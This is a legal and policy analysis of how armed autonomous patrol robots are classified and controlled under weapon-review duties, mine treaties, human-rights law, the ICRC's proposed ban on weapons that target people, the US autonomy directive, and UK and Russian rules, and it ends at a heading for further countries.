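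Those tests would provide almost no information about the "fires by itself" position. To assess it, reviewers need to know how often the software mistakes civilians for soldiers and whether it recognises people who surrender or are wounded. A specification that covers only the detection of people does not include this information. Reviewers should withhold approval for automatic fire at people until tests provide it, or approve only a use in which other safeguards make up for the missing ability.

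The robot's behaviour after it loses its link also needs examining. If signal loss switches the robot from the first mode to the second, a finding that covers only approved shots is incomplete. A finding is also incomplete if it does not cover settings, such as the confidence threshold, that an operator can change enough to alter whom the robot attacks.

A software update should trigger another review if it could change what the gun hits, when it fires, or what the operator understands about the target. Retraining the recognition software and unlocking an automatic mode both meet this test, but a clearer battery display normally does not. A navigation update is harder to classify, because it may leave the gun unchanged yet send a robot in automatic mode along a road that more civilians use.

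The December draft called for review only of modifications with a "significant impact". Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because it invited permissive readings. But reviewing every change in full would be slow, and an army at war may install updates every week. Reviewers could agree on a fixed set of tests in advance, run them on each version, and reopen the full review if the results got worse or the update added a new function.

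Bolting a gun onto a supply vehicle also calls for a review, even if the army has used both for years. The unarmed vehicle was not a weapon, and any earlier review of the gun probably assumed that a soldier would stand behind it. Once the gun is mounted, the operator sees through a camera, commands arrive late, and recoil may shake a light chassis enough to spoil the aim. Soldiers often make such conversions in workshops near the front, and the lawyers who conduct reviews may never hear of them. An army can handle this by approving a standard conversion once and requiring units to report any departure from it.

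Passing a legal review shows only that people can use the weapon lawfully under certain conditions, and the soldier who operates the switch must be told what those conditions are.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

A state is responsible for violations its armed forces commit when they use the robot, and may have to pay compensation, even if nobody proves that any individual meant to break the law. It cannot avoid this responsibility by blaming the software, because its own forces chose to deploy the robot.

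Criminal responsibility depends on what individuals did and knew. An operator who remotely shoots a person they know to be a civilian can be guilty of a war crime, and so can one who knowingly approves that target under semi-automatic control. Approving a target without looking is a harder case, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, whereas some other courts have accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians.

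Commanders are responsible for unlawful orders they give. They can also be liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A developer might be liable for knowingly helping to build a robot meant for unlawful attacks. An unintentional defect is more likely to lead to a civil claim than a prosecution, and the claim's chances of success depend on national law.

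The argument that automatic control leaves a gap in responsibility starts from these requirements. Suppose the patrol robot, firing by itself, kills a child carrying a length of pipe. The operator switched it on as ordered, the commander relied on a favourable review, and the developer met the army's specification. None of them chose the child as a target or knew that the robot would shoot. Command responsibility does little to help, because it covers crimes by subordinates and a robot cannot commit a crime. Stop Killer Robots (2026) concludes that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control, and Panama made a similar point in the final negotiations.

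The counterargument is that a person launched the attack by switching the robot on. The December draft rejects any transfer of responsibility to machines, and a court would ask what that person knew and which precautions they took. If test reports showed that the robot confused pipes with rifles, and the commander knew that children used the road, the claim that nobody could have foreseen the death would fail. A prosecutor might still struggle to prove intent, but the commander could face disciplinary action or charges under national law for negligence.

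The reply is convincing where people knew of the danger or should have known. It does not fully answer the case in which everyone took reasonable care and the robot failed unforeseeably. Criminal law doesn't punish that kind of accident with a conventional shell either, so the gap existed before automatic control. Automatic control can widen the gap, however, by replacing a decision about one visible person with several earlier decisions by people who each saw only part of the risk.

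Good records would narrow the gap. The robot should log who switched on the automatic mode, which limits they set, which software version was running and what the sensors recorded before each shot. The army should keep proof that the commander received the test results, including the known failures. Without these records, investigators may be unable to tell an unforeseeable fault from a risk that someone knowingly accepted. The removal of "traceable" from the group's text therefore matters to victims as well as engineers.

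## Robots that guard against people: landmine law, peacetime law and a proposed ban

A robot that fires when it detects a person resembles a landmine, because its victim sets it off. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes mines that react to a person or object as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". But the mine treaties' definitions don't cover a robot with a machine gun, though they can cover one packed with explosives.

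### What makes a weapon a mine

Amended Protocol II to the CCW restricts mines, booby-traps and similar devices. It had 107 parties in July 2025, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. They include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention, also called the Ottawa Treaty, bans anti-personnel mines outright. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer them.

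Under the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a mine is a munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface and designed to be exploded by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person ...". It is an anti-personnel mine if it is "primarily" designed to be set off by people and will injure or kill them. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, known as the Mine Ban Convention, drops the word "primarily". It also covers munitions "designed to be placed", so a mine in a warehouse counts.

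Neither treaty defines "munition". The word ordinarily means something a weapon uses up, such as a shell or a cartridge, so a reusable vehicle with a gun is not one. But French wording of the Protocol's definition, in a United Nations conference document, uses the broader word *engin*, which could cover a whole machine. The word "munition" alone is therefore a weak basis for excluding a robot.

It is also unclear whether a robot counts as "placed". A robot parked at a crossroads might, because it is on the ground and neither definition requires a soldier to put it there by hand. It is harder to call a moving robot "placed", or to argue that a patrol vehicle's maker designed it to be placed. National law can be wider, as in Canada, whose Act covers munitions "designed, altered or intended" to be placed. That would include a supply robot that soldiers had converted.

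The clearest difference is that a machine gun does not explode when it fires. Propellant burns inside the cartridge and drives out a bullet, whereas the French text explicitly requires the *engin* itself to explode. A grenade launcher is a slightly harder case because its grenade may explode on touching a person, but the grenade is fired through the air, not placed near the ground. Zimbabwe's law, as published in ZimLII's *Anti-Personnel Mines (Prohibition) Act*, is even clearer because it defines a mine as an "explosive device".

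| Element | Patrol robot with a machine gun, firing by itself | Fixed sentry gun, firing by itself | Explosive-carrying vehicle that waits for a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition | No, apart from its ammunition | No, apart from its ammunition | Yes, because the explosion uses it up |
| Placed on or near the ground | Arguably, when parked | Yes | Yes, once it stops to wait |
| A person's presence sets it off | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its sensor reacts to people |
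| Explodes | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Not a mine | Not a mine | Anti-personnel mine |

The invented patrol robot is therefore not a mine in either switch position.

An explosive-carrying vehicle is a mine only if it stays in place and waits for a victim. Iran's Heidar-1 would not qualify, because it was meant to drive under a tank and explode. If the same vehicle parked beside a road and its sensor reacted only to tanks, it would be an anti-vehicle mine, which the Protocol restricts and the Convention allows. If a pedestrian could also trigger the sensor, the vehicle's classification would be disputed. A government could argue under the Protocol that the design was "primarily" for vehicles, but the Convention's definition makes that argument harder.

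Under the Protocol, an anti-personnel version must have self-destruction and self-deactivation features or be placed in a marked, fenced and monitored area that keeps civilians out. Stricter rules apply to "remotely-delivered" mines, which arrive by artillery, rocket, aircraft or similar means. A vehicle that drives itself into position probably does not arrive by "similar means", since the examples all involve launching or dropping the mine.

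### When a gun may be a booby-trap

The Protocol's definition of a booby-trap covers any device designed or adapted to kill or injure that "functions unexpectedly" when someone approaches an apparently harmless object or performs an apparently safe act. The device does not have to explode, so a sentry gun hidden in a shed and set to fire when the door opens would easily fit.

The patrol robot is a closer case because hiding it could change its legal category without any change to its software. An armed vehicle in plain view does not look harmless. But if soldiers hid it under a tarpaulin beside a footpath and set it to fire by itself, walking along the path would be an apparently safe act and the shot would be unexpected. The army would then have to take feasible precautions such as fences, signs and warnings. In a town where no ground fighting was under way or imminent, it could use the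 robot only on or near a military objective, or with measures to protect civilians.

The Protocol also has a rule for mines that throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees, the mines most like a sentry gun. Soldiers may use them without a fence for up to 72 hours if the mines are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out. The rule does not apply to guns, but it is a useful model for armies in limiting automatic fire.

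### Mines that an operator sets off

A command-detonated mine explodes when a soldier sends a signal, usually while watching the target. The victim's presence does not set it off, so it falls outside both definitions. A party to the Mine Ban Convention can therefore detonate a directional charge by command wire but cannot attach a tripwire to the same charge.

The Protocol puts some operator-fired weapons in a category called "other devices", which covers manually emplaced munitions and devices that someone sets off by hand or by remote control. Read literally, this could include a remotely operated sentry gun that soldiers bolted to a roof, but also an ordinary machine gun on a tripod. The category makes more sense if it is limited to devices that soldiers leave in place, like the mines and booby-traps the Protocol also covers. In any case, a robot that drives to its position is not manually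 emplaced.

Semi-automatic control resembles command detonation because neither weapon attacks until a person acts. But a soldier who detonates a mine by wire has usually found the target without help, whereas a robot's operator may look only at people the software has flagged. Unlike a mine, which is used up after one decision, a robot can also keep presenting people for approval all night. Mine law sets no standard for how carefully the operator must look, so it does not solve the problem of approval becoming routine.

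The comparison is more helpful for machines with two modes. A charge fitted with both a firing wire and a tripwire is still designed for a victim to set off, even if soldiers only ever use the firing wire. On a strict reading, a party to the Convention cannot keep it in that form. The same reasoning applies to an explosive vehicle that waits for an operator's command but switches to a proximity sensor when the enemy jams its radio, because its design includes a mine even if no one ever jams it.

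### States that have left the Mine Ban Convention

Five states had left the Convention by 3 December 2026, all of them near Russia. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) lists them and describes Poland's withdrawal as the last to take effect.

| State | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 |
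| Poland | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine remains in the treaty but says it has "suspended" it for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts reject this because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends.

These departures don't affect robots with machine guns, which the Convention never covered, but they do affect explosive-carrying vehicles. Poland may now build one that waits for enemy soldiers, subject to Amended Protocol II, which still binds all five states. Germany may not even store one. Russia and the United States never joined the Convention, so only the Protocol's restrictions apply to them.

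Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls this the highest annual total since 2020 and says new use and production of anti-personnel mines contributed to it.

### Guarding a base or border in peacetime

Amended Protocol II applies to armed conflicts and expressly excludes riots and isolated violence. According to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, Austria stated when it joined that it understood provisions suitable for peacetime to apply at all times, but that is one state's interpretation. In peacetime, human rights law sets the more important limits on a guard robot.

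Guards in peacetime may not shoot someone who poses no immediate threat, although soldiers in an armed conflict may generally shoot enemy soldiers who pose none. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises the human rights rules as allowing force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms, which courts use when interpreting the right to life, permit intentional killing only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Guards therefore may not intentionally kill someone merely for trespassing, smuggling or cutting through a fence.

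With the patrol robot's switch on "operator approves", the operator could lawfully fire only in rare cases, such as when an attacker is about to shoot someone and nothing else will stop the attack. When the person is 400 m away, the operator usually has an alternative to firing. A person on foot needs nearly five minutes to cover that distance, and in that time a patrol car averaging 30 km/h could arrive from more than 2 km away. The operator could meanwhile use a loudspeaker, if the robot has one. The operator has no milder way to use the gun, because a 12.7 mm bullet is very likely to kill anyone it hits.

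Replacing a guard with a robot also removes one of the main justifications for shooting. A guard may shoot an attacker who is about to kill them. If the attacker threatens only the robot, no life is at stake, and the operator may have to let the attacker destroy it.

Using the "fires by itself" position in peacetime would be unlawful, because the robot detects only that a person is present and cannot tell whether that person is about to kill someone. A sign warning that the robot shoots intruders would not make this lawful, since a trespasser who ignores a sign still has a right to life. A more sophisticated robot might fire only at someone who was already shooting, but it would still have to distinguish the attacker from a guard shooting back and detect when the attacker gave up. An army that uses the patrol robot in wartime should therefore lock off its automatic mode before returning it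 to peacetime guard duty.

Guards also meet ordinary criminals during wars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief means to help the enemy, the theft may count as taking part in the fighting, which would make the thief a lawful target while it lasts. If the thief only wants to sell the weapons, soldiers may use force to stop the theft, but only within the limits on law enforcement. A robot's camera would show the same thing in both cases, because they differ only in the thief's purpose.

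### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026 it proposed that the expert group's report include a paragraph banning the development and use of LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way.

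The proposal's wording comes from mine law, but it replaces "exploded" with "triggered" and omits munitions and placement. Those changes remove the requirements that keep a machine-gun robot outside the mine treaties. However, the proposal is narrower than the Mine Ban Convention in that it covers development and use but does not mention stockpiling or transfer.

The ICRC's main argument is that a general target profile cannot account for all the signs that a person is protected. It points out that someone laying down a rifle to surrender and someone preparing to shoulder one may look alike to a sensor. Even people disagree about what some signals mean. The United States and Canada treat a white flag as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender.

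The danger grows with the number of robots. One robot that fails to recognise a wounded soldier may cause a single unlawful death, but a swarm with the same fault could kill everyone in a trench, including those who had stopped fighting. The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, known as denying quarter. The ICRC also expects these weapons, once they exist, to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

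There is also an ethical objection to autonomous weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who says they reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This objection would still apply if better software reduced the weapons' mistakes, but people who judge weapons only by their results will find it less persuasive.

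The proposed ban would cover only some autonomous weapons. ICRC legal expert Gisel told Al-Monitor (2026) that prohibitions were essential for two categories, unpredictable weapons and those that target people. The ICRC distinguishes applying force "directly" to people from applying it to objects, so a weapon that attacks a tank would not fall under the ban on targeting people merely because the tank has a crew.

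### Objections and replies

One objection is that existing law is enough, as Russia has argued about autonomous weapons in general. If a robot cannot recognise surrender, using it where people may surrender is already likely to be unlawful. The ICRC accepts that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits it wants, but argues that reviews are not enough because states disagree about what existing law requires.

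A specific ban would make enforcement easier, because critics would only have to show that people could trigger the gun. Under existing law, they have to show that a particular robot was too unreliable for a particular road, using test results that the army keeps secret. But the ban would also prohibit any uses that are lawful today, and it would bind only the states that accepted it.

The hardest objection to answer is that the ban would prevent some defensive uses. This objection is weak for systems that shoot down missiles or shells, because they target objects and the ban would not cover them. It is stronger for a small outpost facing a night assault by infantry. Suppose the outpost has a fenced zone with no civilians inside, and the attackers have jammed the link to its robots. Automatic fire might then save the defenders' lives with little risk to civilians.

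The ICRC replies that attackers can be wounded or surrender inside a fence too. Armies can reduce the need for automatic fire by running a cable from the robots to a nearby bunker. But a cable can break, and a few defenders may not be able to review every target. In such cases the ban would put defenders at a real military disadvantage, and its supporters have to argue that the wider protection justifies this.

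Other critics say that robots could be more precise than frightened soldiers, because a robot does not panic and can wait for a clear view without risking a soldier's life. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) replies that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. Those wars are weak evidence about guard robots, because the destruction also depended on what commanders chose to attack and with which weapons.

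A better reply is that aiming accurately and judging whether someone may be shot are different abilities, since a robot can hit the person it aimed at even if that person was surrendering. If trials showed that software recognised surrender and wounds more reliably than soldiers do, the ICRC's legal argument would be much weaker, but its ethical argument would not.

The mine precedent has limits too. A buried mine can kill a child decades after a war, whereas a robot's battery runs down and its owner can drive it away. The five withdrawals also show that governments may abandon a ban when they feel threatened. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. It prefers the example of blinding laser weapons, which states banned in 1995 before any army had fielded them. In its position paper, the ICRC argues that a ban on anti-personnel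 autonomous weapons would likewise work best before anyone develops them, and says that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects. The opportunity for an early ban may not last long, because jamming is pushing armies to automate.

The proposal's prospects are poor for now. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes the wider debate as stuck on whether to negotiate a binding treaty at all, and the November Review Conference did not settle that question. The ICRC has not dropped the idea. On 3 December 2026, its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a call to "revisit" the proposed ban.

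### How the ban would affect patrol robots

The proposed ban applies to LAWS that are "designed or used" to be triggered by people, so a robot's design could be enough to prohibit it. The expert group's Chair suggested that a robot with a switchable automatic mode counts as a LAWS even when that mode is off. If so, an army could not make the invented robot lawful by leaving it on "operator approves". It would have to remove the automatic mode or change what can trigger it.

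| Version of the patrol robot | Likely result under the ban |
|---|---|
| Automatic mode aboard, switch on "fires by itself" | Prohibited, even if an operator can veto each shot |
| Automatic mode aboard, switch on "operator approves" | Prohibited if capability decides what is a LAWS; otherwise arguable |
| No automatic mode, operator approves each target | Allowed |
| Fires by itself only at tanks and similar military vehicles | Allowed, if people cannot trigger it |
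| Detects people, warns them and alerts an operator | Allowed |

The fourth version would need careful testing. Software that recognises tanks might also react to a person standing in front of one, or to a tractor with a driver. The ICRC would add further limits on the duration, area and surroundings of this version's use.

Under the ban, a guard robot could keep most of its useful functions. It could still patrol by itself, find people in the dark, follow them with its camera and keep its gun ready while an operator decided whether to fire. It would lose the ability to shoot people when no operator was available, which armies worried about jamming are most likely to want.

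## How national rules classify the same robot

National rules, unlike paragraph 25 of the expert group's report, determine who must approve an armed robot before soldiers receive it. The United States has published the most detailed rules, in Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The United Kingdom, Russia, China, South Korea, Israel and Ukraine have made much less public, and none is known to have published military definitions of automatic and semi-automatic fire.

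Official documents also differ in how binding they are. A statute binds a government until the legislature changes it. A military order binds the armed forces, but the ministry that issued it can rewrite it or allow exceptions. Ministers can change a policy even more easily. A diplomatic position describes a state's views to other governments and does not necessarily include instructions for its own soldiers.

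### Which version of the US directive applies

The latest confirmed version of the US directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a directive from 2012. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the department 90 days to update the directive and requiring a review every year.

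The department's deadline was 3 September 2026. Whether it met the deadline is unconfirmed, so a newer text may already be in force in December. The memorandum uses the name Department of War, and a newer text may use it too. The classification here follows the 2023 text.

The directive binds the whole department, including the armed forces, but not the Central Intelligence Agency, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, so in that respect it is broader than paragraph 25. It does not apply to unarmed vehicles or mines, so a robot that carries explosives, parks and waits for a victim may fall outside it.

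### The three US definitions

| US term | Definition | Corresponding control mode |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Automatic control, including supervised automatic control |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | An autonomous system designed to let operators stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage | Supervised automatic control |
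| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Semi-automatic control |

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so an operator's veto does not stop a robot from being classed as autonomous. When an operator selects a group of targets, the weapon remains semi-autonomous only if that group is discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too general. The hypothetical patrol robot is autonomous because its permission to fire at anyone until morning is also too general.

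Under the US definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, and decide when to fire. The last function relates to the question of timing that divided states in Geneva. A robot that fires at dawn on a truck its operator selected at dusk is still semi-autonomous. But the US directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and to stop or ask the operator again if it cannot. If the operator intended the attack to happen only that night, the robot should ask again before firing at dawn.

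An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to engage only what an operator has selected. A robot with a finished automatic mode that its army has forbidden soldiers to use seems to meet both definitions. The maker of the patrol robot labelled a switch position "fires by itself", so the maker's intention is clear. Intention is harder to establish when the automatic mode is software left over from development and only an order keeps it switched off.

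The directive classifies some weapons as semi-autonomous largely because of how soldiers use them. A homing missile that finds its target after launch might strike anything in its sensor's view. It counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected target is in view. That classification would be harder to justify if a crew fired the missile carelessly into a crowded area, even though its software would be the same.

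### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* applies the term "human in the loop" only to semi-autonomous weapons.

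The directive requires that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". The phrase cannot mean that a person must approve every shot, because the directive also provides a way to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further intervention. A commander could exercise the judgement beforehand, by deciding where and for how long to switch the weapon on.

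The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban any class of weapon, but it requires permission from the top of the department for some. In War on the Rocks, a former member of the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive recalls that many people inside the department believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside suspected that the department was stockpiling them.

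### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials decide each time. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-highest-ranking US military officer), are the same at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

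Before development, reviewers verify that the design allows human judgement, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to interfere with it, and that the operators' training is ready. The department must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

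Engineers can build and test an early prototype before the first approval, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or a similar milestone. But putting a robot into operational use counts as fielding, so an army cannot avoid the second approval by calling the robot a prototype.

Adding an automatic mode to a remotely controlled robot creates an unreviewed autonomous weapon, so the modified robot needs both approvals unless an exemption applies. The directive therefore covers a case that the expert group's December 2025 draft left unclear. A robot that has already passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The department still has to decide how much retraining of the recognition software counts as a substantial difference.

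### Do the exemptions cover shooting at people?

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks by striking materiel;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles by striking materiel;
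- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

"Materiel" means equipment and supplies, so the exemptions for local defence do not cover human targets. They can cover a gun that shoots down incoming missiles or drones, but not a sentry robot that fires at people approaching a base, even if the base is under attack and an operator is watching. The 2012 directive's exemption for local defence explicitly excluded selecting humans as targets.

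A weapon's exemption depends on its intended use, which can change in the field. Commanders therefore have to make sure that troops get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. For example, soldiers would need a senior review before aiming an automatic anti-drone turret at a footpath, even though its designers did not need one to develop it for use against drones.

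### The patrol robot under US rules

The patrol robot is a semi-autonomous weapon when its switch is set to "operator approves", provided that each approval covers an individual target or a specific group of targets. It is an autonomous weapon when the switch is set to "fires by itself". In that setting, it also counts as operator-supervised if its design lets an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but the specification does not establish that it does.

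The robot needs approval whichever way the switch is set. The directive expressly applies the senior review to weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and no exemption applies because the robot's targets are people. To avoid the review, an army unit would have to order a version without the automatic mode, since promising to leave the switch on "operator approves" would not be enough.

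| Version of the patrol robot | US class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, with both modes | Autonomous weapon with a semi-autonomous mode | Yes |
| No automatic mode; operator approves each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| No automatic mode at first; an update adds one | Autonomous after the update | Yes |
| Fires by itself only at drones attacking the robot, and an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
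| Chooses people by itself and fires rubber bullets | Autonomous | Yes, because the force is kinetic and the targets are people |

The fourth version is exempt only if its automatic mode is limited to materiel. If the software could also aim at the soldier who launched the drone, the exemption would not cover that use.

Even the versions that skip the senior review would need a legal review, realistic testing, and operator training.

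### Who can waive the review

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The vice chairman or any of the under secretaries involved can request the waiver. It covers the requirements for senior approval but not the separate instruction to carry out legal reviews, and no official can waive the law of armed conflict.

Human Rights Watch has urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. But DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive or which weapons the process covers. So outsiders cannot tell whether a robot like this one would be likely to pass, or how often a deputy secretary has waived the review requirement.

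Congress may make the existing review harder to change by writing it into statute. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also says more about what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

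Under those requirements, the patrol robot's compliance would depend partly on features that have not been specified. It would not comply if it lacked either a working stop control or a record of why it fired. The text is not intended as a ban, since it also includes a call for the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It is unconfirmed whether Congress has passed it. If Congress did, a deputy secretary could waive the review only as far as the statute allowed.

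Testing could be the weak point. The draft would make the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The memorandum of June 2026 may also affect robots whose automatic mode only the manufacturer can unlock. It orders the department to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. A manufacturer's lock lets a company do this for the automatic mode. The order followed a dispute earlier that year in which, according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The department could still buy a robot with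 no automatic mode.

### Replace the US definitions or update them?

The order to revise the directive started an argument about how much to change. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call for a new definition in *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026). They argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as the thing that delivers the force, such as a drone, although software elsewhere increasingly decides what to strike. Such software can combine data from many sensors, assign targets and direct hundreds of vehicles. If the directive covers only the vehicles, they argue, its safeguards don't apply to the software that makes the decision.

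They would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", whether built into a munition or running as software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In support, they cite the memorandum, which treats AI as a stack of technologies instead of a single object and calls for commanders at every level to remain accountable. Their main evidence comes from Ukraine, where the Delta system already connects sensors and drones on a large scale. A single strike there by a small piloted drone can require three to six people to carry out, and they expect armies to let software take over much of that work.

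In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions instead. Much of the trouble, in Tan's view, is that people use the existing terms interchangeably and that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine limits how soldiers use them. Both problems call for clearer boundaries between the existing categories more than for new ones.

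The case for an update is stronger, at least for ground robots. As Bondar and Mande acknowledge, the present definition is already based on function. It can therefore cover a watchtower computer that selects people for a robot's gun to shoot, as paragraph 25 does. But another clause excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a department that wanted to leave the computer out could argue that it only processes information. Amending that clause so that it doesn't exclude software that commands weapons would solve the problem without changing the core definition.

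A new definition could also be too broad. Bondar and Mande would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that might include software that plans a supply robot's route or decides which unit gets ammunition first, even though neither selects a target. Sari raised a similar objection to paragraph 25.

An update should settle the conflict between "can" and "intended". If both definitions depended on what the installed software can do, a robot with a forbidden automatic mode would clearly be autonomous. Some homing missiles now classed as semi-autonomous might also change class, because only their crews' tactics keep them from hitting something other than the chosen target. The department could avoid this by listing such missiles separately.

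The two sides of the wider debate also disagree about how fast to move. CSIS wants US forces to start experimenting with autonomy now because Russia is learning from combat. Its evidence on this point is inconsistent, since it reports that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone or vehicle, but later that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He particularly worried that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing local civilians, so that the host country would expel US forces.

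Changing the definitions would not remove that risk. A broad definition with an easy waiver could permit more dangerous weapons than a narrow one with demanding tests.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no statute that classifies autonomous weapons. Its main public statement is a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy does not require someone to supervise every shot. It gives the example of a warship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

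In November 2024, the ministry added JSP 936, a binding internal instruction on the use of AI. It sets out responsibilities for safety, ethics and testing, but does not classify weapons by who approves firing. In 2023, a House of Lords committee had recommended that the government adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

The patrol robot therefore has no official British label in either switch position. With the switch on "operator approves", a person is involved in every attack, but the ministry would still have to ask whether that person could make a real decision. The other position is harder to defend because the warship example depends on missiles that leave no time for a decision, and a person on foot rarely approaches that quickly. Ministers could still decide that limits on area and time were enough human involvement, because the policy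 sets no minimum.

### Russia

Russian engineering distinguishes an *avtomaticheskaya* (automatic) system, which works without a person, from an *avtomatizirovannaya* (automated) system, which includes one. English translations often lose this distinction. GOST 34.003-90, a Soviet-era state standard still in general use, defines an automated system as personnel together with the equipment that automates their work. By that definition, the "automated security systems" at Russia's missile sites would include their operators.

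Another standard, GOST R 60.0.0.4-2019, takes its robot vocabulary from the international standard ISO 8373. It defines a robot in automatic mode as one whose control system follows its task programme. This civilian definition suits a factory arm but does not distinguish between moving, aiming and firing. Russia issues separate military standards, mostly for restricted circulation, and none of the public ones is known to define automatic and semi-automatic control of a robot's weapon.

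Military writers have proposed their own classes. Thomas describes a 2019 article in a Russian military journal that divides robots into three kinds. A programmed robot follows a strict preset programme, an adaptive one adjusts to changing conditions, and an intelligent one organises its own actions while a human mostly watches. A separate scheme sorts robots by generation, from controlled devices through semi-autonomous ones to autonomous robots that learn.

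These classes rank robots by sophistication. If the patrol robot fired at every warm shape that crossed a line, it would be a programmed robot, the simplest of the three, even though no one would have approved its targets. The 2019 article also defines a robot as a system that functions independently of a human, which could exclude the patrol robot whenever its operator has to approve each shot. These definitions come from journal articles, which do not bind Russian units.

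Russia's diplomatic position is more settled. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control over these weapons is an important part of complying with humanitarian law, but that its "specific forms and methods" should be left to states. That leaves Russia's defence ministry free to decide what an operator has to do, and the ministry has not published an order that would let outsiders check what it requires.

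### China, South Korea, Israel and Ukraine

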